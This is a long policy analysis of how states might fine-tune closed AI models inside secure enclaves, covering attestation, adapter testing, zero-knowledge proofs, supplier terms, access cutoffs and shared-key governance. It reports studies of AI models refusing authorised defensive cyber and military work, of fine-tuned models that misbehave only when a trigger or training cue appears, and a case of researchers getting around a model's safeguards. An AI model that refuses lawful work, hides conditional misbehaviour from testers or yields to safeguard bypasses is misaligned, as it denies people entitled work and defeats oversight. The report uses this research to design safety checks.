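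Mixing bad data with good data hid the problem in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions. When the prompt also told it to answer in a code template, the rate was 22.3 per cent. Training on as many as 10,000 good examples after the insecure code didn't remove the effect. GPT-4.1 still misbehaved when prompts contained cues from the training data, even if the insecure code had been labelled as educational. A cyber agency that labels its malware files clearly would therefore still need to test the fine-tuned model.

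For a court, the cue might be the layout of a judgment. The model could then behave well in conversation but badly when drafting rulings, which is what the ministry wants it for. A holder that hasn't seen the training files can't write questions that resemble them, but a program in the enclave could take the format and vocabulary of randomly chosen files, put the standard questions into that form and report only the scores. The test should also include questions in the state's language and compare the tuned model with the base model on the same questions.

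Even a good test can't prove that a model is safe. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce models that misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a specific word. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a test. Testing is therefore much better at catching safeguards weakened by accident than at catching a state that wants to deceive the holder.

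### Filters and frozen layers

An adapter has no effect on a separate filter, often a small AI model, that checks requests before they reach the main model and answers before they reach the user. The holder would have to include the filter in the software that the enclave attests to, because otherwise the host could leave it out. Like the distillation detector, the filter could report only alarms, or it could just block the answer and report nothing.

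Filters also need to work in the state's language. *BYOL* (2026), a paper on adapting models to languages with little text, suggests building separate filters for individual languages or small language families. Filters suit clearly defined dangers, such as instructions for making a pathogen. They are much less likely to detect slightly dishonest legal advice, and deception was the behaviour that changed most in nine of Domingues and colleagues' 13 datasets.

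The holder could also allow training to change only certain layers, which would work if safety depended on a small part of the weights that the holder could freeze. Some research supports that idea, but Seth and colleagues cite a study that found safety and ability too entangled to separate cleanly. In the persona experiment, keeping the malicious pattern out of the weight updates instead of the activations did almost nothing, and 26.6 per cent of answers were still misaligned. Limiting the size of the adapter doesn't help either, since earlier work cited by Domingues and colleagues found that a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment.

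The best evidence for freezing layers comes from Qwen3.8 27B, which hardly changed. LoRA altered the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism that the adapter didn't modify. Domingues and colleagues suggest this may explain the result, but they didn't test it by changing which layers they trained. Freezing layers can also make the adapter worse at its job, as Thinking Machines found when it trained only the attention matrices. A holder would do better to have the training program control the activations, but would first need to confirm that this works on its own model.

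### What a zero-knowledge proof can establish

Most of these rules depend on the approved program having actually run. Attestation is supposed to show this, but researchers have forged attestation reports. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would prove mathematically that the program ran.

Liao, Wang and colleagues presented the first such system for LoRA, *VeriLoRA*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The party that runs the training, called the prover, first publishes *commitments*. These fix the base weights and the starting adapter without revealing them, so the prover can't swap them later. The prover then proves that the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter's update all followed the agreed formulas. The training data stay hidden too.

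VeriLoRA checks a matrix multiplication by turning it into a claim about polynomials and testing the claim at random points. Suppose the prover falsely claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 4x + 2. The two sides agree only at x = 0. If the checker picks x = 10, the left side is 132 and the right side is 142, which exposes the error. VeriLoRA chooses its points from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing. Softmax and similar functions don't fit this form, so the prover splits their numbers into segments and shows that each segment appears in an agreed table with 65,536 entries.

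Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one A100 GPU. Proving a single training step on one example took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 for the slowest, and making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. They describe the proof as about a thousand times slower than ordinary training, but by their figures for the smallest model, 122 seconds against 0.89, it was about 137 times slower.

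If each example contains 2,000 tokens, the ministry's 600 million tokens make 300,000 steps. At 249 seconds per step, proving them all for a 13-billion-weight model would take 2.4 years on one GPU. If the time grows in proportion to model size, proving them for a 400-billion-weight model would take about 73 years on one GPU and cost about $3.2 million at the earlier price of $5 per GPU-hour.

The parties could instead prove a random sample of the steps. Liao and colleagues mention an earlier system, VeriML, that did this for much simpler models. If a host tampered with 5 per cent of the steps, 100 randomly chosen proofs would miss the tampering only 0.6 per cent of the time, but they would almost certainly miss it if the host tampered with a single step.

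The prover also has to read both sides' secrets, the base weights and the training data, so a proof can't replace the enclave. It does protect against a forged report. If the host broke the enclave and ran a different program, it could steal the secrets but couldn't produce a valid proof for the agreed program.

A valid proof shows only that the training followed the stated procedure on some committed data. Betley and colleagues' training of GPT-4o on insecure code would pass, because the training was computed correctly. The holder would still have to test the tuned model's behaviour.

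### Refusals that block lawful work

States have good reason to object to some of the holder's safeguards, although the discussion so far assumes that these are worth keeping as they are. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests that US student teams made to AI models while defending computer systems in an official competition. The models refused or deflected 12.2 per cent of them. The share was 43.8 per cent for requests about securing systems against attack and 34.3 per cent for malware analysis.

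Explaining that the work was authorised didn't help. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. All three models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written to provoke refusals. Outright refusals ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models. In contrast, no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military rules. Those few refusals tended to concern serious matters,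 such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees.

The holder of the weights can remove refusals that block a state's authorised work, so the state doesn't need the power to remove them itself. A typed claim of authorisation is weak evidence, because anyone can make one, but the holder's key server can verify which agency's enclave is requesting the weights. The holder could prepare a version that analyses malware freely but keeps its limits on biological weapons, and release the key only to that agency. FitzGerald and colleagues note that filters are much easier to change than a model's trained behaviour, so the problem is easier to solve when a separate filter causes it.

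A safety test also gives the holder political power. Suppose a state trains a model to plan the defence of a disputed border, and the holder's government sides with the neighbour. The holder could fail the adapter for "dangerous content" and withhold the key. If the test questions are secret, the state can't show that the failure was unfair. Even a holder acting in good faith might impose its own country's views, for example on what counts as discrimination.

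Keeping some questions secret is reasonable, because a state could otherwise train its model to pass. But the two sides can agree in advance on what the test covers and on the passing score. An independent auditor could write the questions, publish their fingerprint so that nobody can change them unnoticed, and show them to the state after retiring them. The passing score also needs some margin, because on a test with 440 questions, a model that gives harmful answers 10 per cent of the time can score almost three percentage points higher or lower by chance. Domingues and colleagues add that results can depend on which AI model judges the answers and where the threshold is set. A state whose adapter narrowly fails should be able to get a second test with new questions and a different judge, even before the two sides settle who has the final say.

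## What do current suppliers allow, and what happens when access ends?

The justice ministry wants to train an adapter on a leading closed model, hide its court files from the model's holder and keep using the result for years. None of the big suppliers' standard offers includes all of that. OpenAI adapts ChatGPT for countries but decides what may change. Google lets customers run Gemini on their own machines but documents no way to train it there. Amazon allows much deeper training, but only in its own cloud. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the ministry could train the adapter, keep its files private and use the result for years, but the best of these models are weaker than the leading closed ones.

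### OpenAI for Countries

When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, it offered to help partner countries build data centres within their borders and to provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT. Partners would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and OpenAI would coordinate the deals with the US government. A local data centre can keep a country's data in the country, but the offer doesn't include a copy of the weights. OpenAI also promises to keep spending on physical and other security to protect its models.

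In the Estonian pilot, the most concrete example so far, students get a version of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's education product, that follows local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI doesn't mention training the model. Documents and instructions could probably supply a curriculum without training, so the pilot isn't evidence that a state can get a model with changed weights.

In February 2026, OpenAI published rules on what localisation may change. In every deployment, including those for governments, OpenAI bans using its models to enable violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate people, or to erode their participation in civic life.

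OpenAI makes further commitments for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of its facts. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything it has added.

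Suppose the law bans naming children in court reports. ChatGPT could leave out a child's name, but it would have to tell the reader that it had removed a name and that the law requires this. If the government wanted ChatGPT to describe a disputed border as settled, the rule on facts would forbid it. If the ministry builds its drafting tool itself on OpenAI's models, OpenAI isn't providing the tool directly to consumers, so the disclosure rule may not apply, but the ban on persecution and surveillance would still apply.

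These rules are based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The rule on facts comes from the Spec's principle that models should take an objective point of view. In products such as ChatGPT, localisation can't override that principle or any of the Spec's other binding rules.

States may still find borderline cases hard to predict. For example, the official name of a disputed region could count as local language or as a claim of fact. The rules can also change, because OpenAI continuously refines the Spec. OpenAI considers feedback from people around the world, but its localisation rules don't give partner countries a veto.

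### Gemini on a customer's own machines

Google sells two versions of Distributed Cloud, its system for running Google software outside Google's data centres, and both can run Gemini. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the *air-gapped* version as fully disconnected and running on hardware that Google supplies. The *connected* version runs on the customer's hardware, while Google manages the software.

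For the connected version, the customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, built exactly to Google's specification, and a Google technician installs the software on site. Google Cloud keeps the model inside enclaves and requires a constant internet connection to check them. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the enclaves shut down until it returns. The holder can therefore turn off a model running in the customer's building. The ministry would own the machine and keep its data at home, but a cut cable or a US government decision could stop its work within the hour.

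Google offers only part of its range this way. The documentation lists one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's faster, cheaper line. In April 2026 Sambi announced a preview of the latest Flash models on newer GPUs. Caution would be one good reason to start with Flash, because the servers use DDR5 memory and Intel's SGX attestation, and TEE.fail attacked that combination. Google may have other, unpublished defences.

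Customers who run Gemini on their own hardware can currently use it only for inference. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, updated in July 2026, describes one function for sending chat requests and another for listing the available models. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* record a public preview in September 2025 and no training feature. Customers can fine-tune Gemini in Google's own cloud, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes.

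Google told customers in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) that retrieval eliminates the need for fine-tuning. That is mostly right when a model needs to use statutes, but retrieval doesn't help a ministry that wants every draft to follow its courts' way of reasoning.

It is less clear whether customers can tune Gemini on the air-gapped version. Neither of Google's announcements mentions a way to do so, but the contract covers tuned models. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last changed in April 2026, Google owns all intellectual property in a *fine-tuned Google model*, meaning a Google model the customer has retrained on its own data. The customer has sole access to it, and Google may not use it even after the contract ends. The customer must then stop using all Google models, including tuned ones,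 and delete them.

Those terms treat a *customer adapter model* differently. Google claims no ownership of an adapter that a customer creates with its own data, as long as it contains none of Google's existing intellectual property. The ministry's LoRA file could arguably fall under either definition, because it is an adapter made from the ministry's data but also the product of fine-tuning a Google model. Which definition applies determines whether the ministry may keep the file, so the ministry would want the contract to name LoRA adapters.

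The contract also limits the ministry's control over the model. Only Google operates its generative models on the air-gapped system, even if the system is in the ministry's own building. Customers use the models through an interface and may not download any part of them.

葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, reports that Google plans a third option, which is to add Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated. This is a standalone copy of Google's cloud run by independent local partners, such as S3NS in France. The local operator could keep the system running for 12 months without a connection to Google and could block updates. Google hasn't given a launch date, and the new service would still need approval in France. It is also unclear whether customers will be able to tune Gemini there.

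### Amazon's Nova Forge

Amazon offers the deepest training of a closed model. With Nova Forge, customers start from an early *checkpoint*, a copy of one of Amazon's Nova models saved before its training was complete. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, argues that a finished model is hard to adapt to a new field and tends to lose old skills if it trains only on the customer's data. Customers therefore mix their own data with data that Amazon has selected. Mixing the data addresses the kind of loss that Latam-GPT seems to have suffered, and a state that wants to add a language could use Nova Forge for continued pretraining. Customers can also write their own reward functions for reinforcement learning, according to the software company WorkOS.

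AWS promises that every model a customer builds on SageMaker, its training service, stays the customer's. In practice, the customer has exclusive use of the model, but only inside Amazon's cloud. WorkOS reports that AWS doesn't hand over the raw weights and that customers can't move the models elsewhere. AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model* says these models must stay in a storage area that Amazon manages. Customers can run them on SageMaker or on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, although WorkOS describes Bedrock as the only option.

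That arrangement satisfies non-release and shows that a holder can permit far more than LoRA without giving up its weights. But it gives much less protection to the ministry's data. AWS's *Nova Forge Region Availability* lists only two regions, Virginia and Oregon, so the unpublished court files would have to go to the United States, and Amazon would be both holder and host.

Amazon also lets some customers change how the model filters content. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* mentions these moderation settings for Nova Lite and Nova Pro. If filters block a cyber agency's work, it might find changing them more useful than training. WorkOS points out that customisation shifts responsibility for safety onto the customer.

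### Open weights as the alternative

A state that wants to keep its model even if a supplier ends access can start from open weights. Google publishes Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights. Google can't revoke the licence for people who follow its terms, so the ministry could download Gemma once and store its own copy offline.

The ministry doesn't have to run the model itself. 최 (2026) reports in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* that AWS began offering three Gemma 4 models on its European Sovereign Cloud in September 2026. The service processes all requests in Brandenburg, Germany, and gives its operators no access to what users send or receive. If Amazon stopped the service, the ministry could load the same weights, and any adapter it had trained and kept, on another company's machines. Google also supports training these models,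 according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

| Offer | Who holds the base weights | Who hosts | What the customer can change | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI | Data centres that may be in the country | Language, tone and local content, within OpenAI's rules | Not specified in the public offer |
| Gemini, connected | Google | The customer, on its own server | Prompts and retrieval | No tuned model to own |
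| Gemini, air-gapped | Google | Customer's site or a partner's, with Google operating the model | Prompts and retrieval; Google announces no tuning of Gemini | Google owns tuned Google models; the customer has sole use until the contract ends |
| Nova Forge | Amazon | Amazon | Anything from continued pretraining to reinforcement learning | The customer, but only inside Amazon's cloud |
| Gemma 4 | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone | Everything | The customer |

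### How long a tuned model lasts

A closed supplier can also stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI has let customers train their own versions of its models on uploaded examples without negotiating a contract. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page describes how the company is ending this service.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
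| 23 October 2026 | Removal date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and two older models |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can start a new self-serve training job |

Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for a generally available model and three for a specialised variant. Preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods.

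Base models don't stay available for long. The GPT-4.1 nano version that customers could tune dates from 14 April 2025, and its removal date came 18 months later. If the ministry had spent six months clearing its files for training, it would have had about a year to use the tuned model. OpenAI recommends newer base models as replacements for the tuned models it is removing, so the customer has to repeat the tuning. After 6 January, the customer can't do that through the self-serve system.

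A government has more bargaining power than an ordinary customer and may be able to negotiate a private arrangement. OpenAI says some developers can pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its official shutdown. A court system that has tested one version could benefit more from keeping it than from getting access to the newest model.

### The June 2026 order

OpenAI's customers had months to prepare, but the US government gave Anthropic's customers no warning. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

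According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using the Fable and Mythos models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that critics were astonished that the order covered even close allies such as Britain.

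The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, but a foreign ministry using Fable would have lost access whether the government or Anthropic was right.

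Access came back in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the first to regain access were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It was still negotiating Mythos 5 access for more partners, including foreign ones. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

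Fable was unavailable for 19 days, including 12 full working days. If the justice ministry had used it at the rate assumed earlier, three million requests would have gone unanswered. When the model returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A ministry would have had to repeat its tests before relying on the model again.

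A state can't assume that export controls won't affect its access to a model just because the weights never cross a border. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm briefing, US officials had held since 2009 that using software remotely isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. The June letter treated remote access to a model as an export anyway. Mayer Brown calls this novel, and one customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. But Anthropic had to obey it at once, and a court ruling months later would not have helped a ministry that needed its drafts that week.

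On the same day as the exemption, another developer released a new model only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. A state could therefore lose access to a model it already uses or wait longer than others for a new one. *Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) links the American "kill switch" with a wave of new European and British measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

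Such an order would have affected Google's installations differently. The connected version would have stopped 30 minutes after Google ended its checks. Google Cloud Dedicated could technically have kept running throughout the episode, but its local operator would still have had to decide whether to defy an order addressed to its supplier.

### Why an adapter can't simply move

Suppose the ministry had trained an adapter on a model that then became unavailable, but had a readable copy of the adapter file. The file would contain B and A from the formula y = Wx + BAx, but not W. B and A were trained to correct the mistakes of one particular W, and another model makes different mistakes.

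The one-weight model from the start shows the problem. With w = 3 and x = 2, it gives 6, but the right answer is 10. An adapter that adds 2 to the weight corrects this, since 5 × 2 = 10. A better model with w = 4.5 gives 9 without the adapter, which is nearly right. With the same adapter, it gives 6.5 × 2 = 13, which is worse.

Real models also use different numbers to represent the same thing. Suppose the old model represents court language as (1, 0), and the adapter's matrix A is (1, 0). Their product is 1, so the adapter switches on for court judgments. If the new model represents court language as (0, 1), the product is 0, so the adapter stays off for judgments and switches on for whatever the new model represents as (1, 0), which might be recipes. If the new model's layers are 6,144 numbers wide instead of 8,192, the adapter's matrices don't fit.

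If the two models differed only by a rotation R, so that the new activation is Rx, the ministry could convert the adapter by replacing A with ARᵀ, because

**(ARᵀ)(Rx) = Ax.**

B needs a similar correction on the output side. To find R, somebody has to run the same texts through both models and compare the activations. Independently trained models won't match this neatly, so the conversion would lose something. The comparison also requires the old model's activations, which a closed supplier normally doesn't show. After a cutoff, only the holder can produce them.

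Transferring fine-tuning from one model to another has worked best so far when the models are closely related. Xiao and colleagues trained layers around an emulator, and those layers lost only about 5 per cent of the benefit of full fine-tuning when moved into the full model. The adapter trained on a pruned Llama 2 70B improved the full model's mathematics but barely improved its common-sense reasoning.

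Both experiments used a smaller model made from the larger one. A ministry that loses Claude and turns to Gemma would be moving between models from different companies, so it should treat these results as a best case. Adapters might carry over to the same supplier's next model if the supplier made it by training the old one further. If the supplier started again from random weights, the two models may be no more alike than models from competing suppliers. Only the supplier knows which it did, and only the supplier can test the old adapters on the new model before retiring the old one.

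Proxy tuning avoids the problem, because the state trains and keeps a small open model, which it uses to steer a large one. If the large model becomes unavailable, the state can use the small model and its untuned version to steer another. With the byte-based method described earlier, the new model can have a different vocabulary. The ministry would give up some quality for this portability, especially on tasks that require new skills. It would also need access to the replacement's scores for the whole vocabulary, so the replacement would probably be an open model.

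### What survives a cutoff

The ministry's training data survive if it kept its own copy. The 200 million tokens of judgments would fit on a memory stick, and the expensive work of selecting, cleaning and anonymising them doesn't depend on any model. The same is true of a dated archive of statutes. A state that had used Nova Forge would lose more, because Amazon owns its half of the training mixture, which was included to prevent forgetting.

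Test sets also remain usable after a cutoff, and they matter more then because the ministry can use them to find a replacement model that drafts acceptable rulings. But customers sometimes keep them only on the supplier's system. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers stored and ran such tests, to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to close a month later. It set the same closing date for its store of reusable prompts. A ministry that kept its tests or prompts only there would have to copy them before that date.

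Google's air-gapped terms treat a model's output as the customer's data, but forbid using it to build a similar model or to replace a Google model. Under terms like these, the ministry can file and quote the old model's drafts but can't use them to train its successor. That would exclude a large source of training data, because after a year the ministry would have millions of drafts, many of them approved by judges. Final rulings that judges wrote or rewrote themselves are probably safer to use, but the contract would have to specify whether that includes rulings that began as machine drafts.

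Retraining is cheap if the data are ready. For an adapter on Gemma 4 31B, three passes over the ministry's judgments take

**4 × 31 billion × 600 million ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.**

At the speed and price assumed for the enclave run, that is 33 GPU-hours, or about $165. Ten trial runs would cost $1,650. Renting eight GPUs to run the resulting model for the 19 days of the June shutdown would have added about $18,000, if any were available. Many other customers of the suspended models would have been looking for GPUs too.

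The ministry would notice the difference in quality, because the best open model was well behind the leader on the Thai legal test and an adapter might close only part of such a gap. Staff would have to check drafts more carefully, and the ministry might stop using the tool for difficult cases. Even so, $1,650 is little to pay for a working substitute. It makes sense to train and test the open-model adapter at the same time as the closed one, because starting on the evening of 12 June would have been too late.

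## What would an agreement granting a right to adapt have to settle?

A tested open model would keep the justice ministry's drafting tool running after a cutoff, but the ministry would rather keep the better model. No contract with a supplier can guarantee that, because the supplier has to obey its own government, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A firmer adaptation right would need the supplier's government to sign as well. Published proposals for sharing AI settle few of the terms for such an agreement, though allied states have agreed comparable terms for fighter aircraft and uranium enrichment.

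### What the proposals leave open

Proposals for sharing AI mostly treat access as permission to use a model. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list three ways to share a model: through applications, through programming interfaces or as open weights. Their chapter on access mentions modification only as an advantage of open models. Yet one of the three motives they give for sharing is technological self-determination, which a state can hardly get from a model it can't change. They also point out that fine-tuning takes computing power, data and skilled staff, so a legal right to adapt a model would do little for a state that lacks any one of them.

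Other proposals are broader. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) aims to redistribute economic gains, transfer technology and skills, and prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. An adaptation right would help transfer technology but could also spread dangerous capabilities. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled cross-border flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications, but doesn't list models. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US could offer monitored access to its best private models to draw states into agreements on safe AI. It also distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. An adaptation right could share both, since a state that trains a cyber-defence model gains some power.

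*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) comes closest to an adaptation right. It imagines a frontier AI project run by the United States with its allies and private companies. The project could send the model's weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which could fine-tune the model and offer access to it in that country. An international agency could check that these licensees don't copy the model or train it in ways that create dangerous capabilities, much as inspectors check that nuclear power stations don't divert fuel. Sending out the weights would breach non-release unless they stayed in enclaves that the licensees couldn't read. Belfield considers several voting systems but expects the US government to make the main decisions, while allies would be notified and consulted and could always leave.

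Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips that would give the recipient more security. An added processor would check and restrict what each chip runs, so a state could share a model that it could never take back. The recipient could use the model in complete privacy but couldn't extract the weights or remove the safeguards. Their description of this kind of sharing doesn't mention training. To allow training, the chips would have to distinguish a harmless adapter from one that removes safeguards, which is hard even for a human tester. Aarne and Petrie also expect such chips to need new tamper protection, and warn that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

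### Programming a fighter without its source code

Partners in the F-35 programme can customise part of the US fighter aircraft without having its source code. Pilots rely on a mission data file, which describes the radars and missiles that may be nearby and how to counter them (Aronson, *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*). Air forces face different threats, so they have reason to want their own files.

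In 2009, a US official said that no partner would get the F-35's source code. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009) reports that this included all eight countries that had helped pay for the aircraft's development. The partners had asked for the code, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eglin as Software Central?* reports that the US planned to offer a reprogramming facility instead.

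The partners now have laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* describes their staffing and rules. In the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025), Justin Bronk of the defence think tank RUSI described the levels of access.

| Laboratory | Staff | What the partners can change |
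|---|---|---|
| UK and Australia | 40 British, 20 Australian, 30 US | Mission data and electronic warfare files, with more access than any other partner |
| Italy and Norway | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian, 35 US | Their own mission data, with less access |
| All other countries | 40 US | Mission data, with US staff supporting them |

The supported countries pay the full cost. They may not run independent tests outside the continental United States, and US citizens must carry out certain tasks to protect American technology. Aronson adds that US policy requires partners to develop the files in the United States.

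Within these limits, the partners do real work. Italy's team finished its first file ahead of schedule, although its leader said it would have taken much longer without American training. The preparation took years. The first Italian arrived in 2017, and the laboratory was accepted in September 2021 (F-35 Joint Program Office, *Norway Italy Reprogramming Lab Formally Accepted*, 2021). A state that negotiates a right to adapt should therefore also ask for training and places for its staff.

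The comparison is weaker than it looks. A mission data file is information that fixed software reads, so it is more like the ministry's archive of statutes than like an adapter. A bad file can mislead a pilot, but it doesn't change the aircraft's code. An adapter changes the model's own calculations and can weaken refusals on subjects that the adapter's training data never mention.

The partners also have aircraft at home. In the Ministry of Defence's *F-35 Aircraft* (2025), a British minister says the UK can operate its F-35s when and where it chooses. Bronk knows of no switch that would let the US disable them at once, but says that losing American software support could make the fleet very difficult to operate in the medium term. A model that needs a key from abroad can stop working much sooner. However, an enclave could protect secrets better than the laboratories do. Italian and Norwegian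 staff work alongside more than twice as many Americans, while an enclave could let the ministry keep its files from the holder's staff altogether.

### Centrifuges as black boxes

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations, but a state can also use them to make material for bombs. In a *black-box* arrangement, the operator runs the machines without learning how to build them. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) considers this a viable way to use sensitive technology without spreading it.

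Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty of this kind in 2005 (UK government, *Cardiff Agreement*, 2005). The French company Areva wanted to use centrifuges developed by Urenco, a company set up under an earlier treaty between the other three countries. Areva and Urenco became equal owners of a new company, ETC, which makes the centrifuges. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a US think tank, ETC owns and controls all the secret know-how that Urenco uses to design and build centrifuge plants.

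The treaty entitles both owners to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, but owning shares in ETC gives them no access to its classified information. A committee with one member from each government supervises the arrangement and must decide unanimously, including on any transfer of the technology outside the four countries. Areva can therefore decide how much uranium to enrich, within the treaty's peaceful-use rules, but it is entitled only to finished machines, not to the knowledge needed to redesign them.

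That guarantee of supply is stronger than anything in the AI offers described earlier, but it came with conditions. The governments must help ETC obtain any centrifuge technology that comes out of plants using its machines. They also may not support commercial centrifuge research elsewhere unless ETC has first declined the project. The ministry should refuse similar conditions for AI, which could force it to hand its adapter to the holder or stop it from improving its open-model fallback.

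A small state might not get such a deal for AI, for three reasons. First, France's national company owns half of ETC, whereas a beneficiary state would usually own no share of the holder. Second, copying a centrifuge takes factories and special materials, but anyone who extracts a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Third, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but they have no instrument for measuring an adapter's purpose.

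Black boxes also don't stop the host from misusing the machines. *Multilateral nuclear fuel supply guarantees & spent fuel management* warns that a state leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty might quickly reconfigure a commercial plant to make highly enriched uranium. Similarly, a state could train an AI model to plan cyberattacks without ever seeing its weights.

### Purposes, methods and ownership

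An agreement could list everything the state may do with the model, or only what it may not do. A list of permitted uses is easier to enforce, because the holder's key server can recognise each agency's enclaves. But the state would have to ask about every new use, which might reveal its plans. A short list of banned uses gives the state more freedom and suits ordinary ministries. An agency that needs a version with fewer refusals could apply for a separate licence. Both kinds of list still need someone to enforce them, because whether a computation is malicious often depends on what somebody does with the result, as Aarne and Petrie point out.

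The agreement could list approved training programs by their fingerprints, along with the highest adapter rank and the number of exports allowed. It also needs a deadline for reviewing new programs, or the holder could refuse a method by never answering. If the holder misses the deadline of, say, 60 days, the request could go to an independent auditor whose decision binds both sides. A missed deadline shouldn't count as approval, since an unreviewed program might copy the weights.

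The state should own the adapter, and the agreement should name LoRA files to avoid the uncertainty in Google's terms. Ownership should mean that the holder of the model's weights can't use the adapter, copy it or train on it. When the agreement ends, the ministry should keep its encrypted copy of the adapter, its training data and its tests. The ministry also needs permission to train other models on the final rulings its judges signed, including those that began as machine drafts.

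### Who approves a job when several parties hold the key

If a group of states controls the base weights, its members may not want any one of them to hold the whole key. They can split it so that a chosen number of them must cooperate to release it. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three states should be able to release it. They draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give each state one point on it, with heights of 10, 13 and 16 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two points determine the line, and so its height at x = 0, which is the key, but a single point is consistent with any key. Real systems use clock arithmetic, and they replace the line with a curve when more than two parties must cooperate.

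For a training job, each party's server would send its share of the key to the attested enclave, the only place the complete key would exist. If there are n parties and k shares are needed, any n − k + 1 parties can block a job by withholding their shares. Any k parties could steal the model by colluding to decrypt the weights, if they have the encrypted file. The last column of the table below assumes five parties, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing in a given year.

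| Shares needed | Parties needed to block a job | Parties needed to steal the model | Chance of a blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% |

Allies often refuse together, so the chance of a blockage under the lower thresholds is probably higher than if each country decided independently. Requiring three of five shares still looks like a reasonable compromise if the key servers are in five countries, because one government's order would then remove only one share. The company that built the model might insist that its own share always be required, which would protect the weights against a coalition of states but also give the company's government back its veto.

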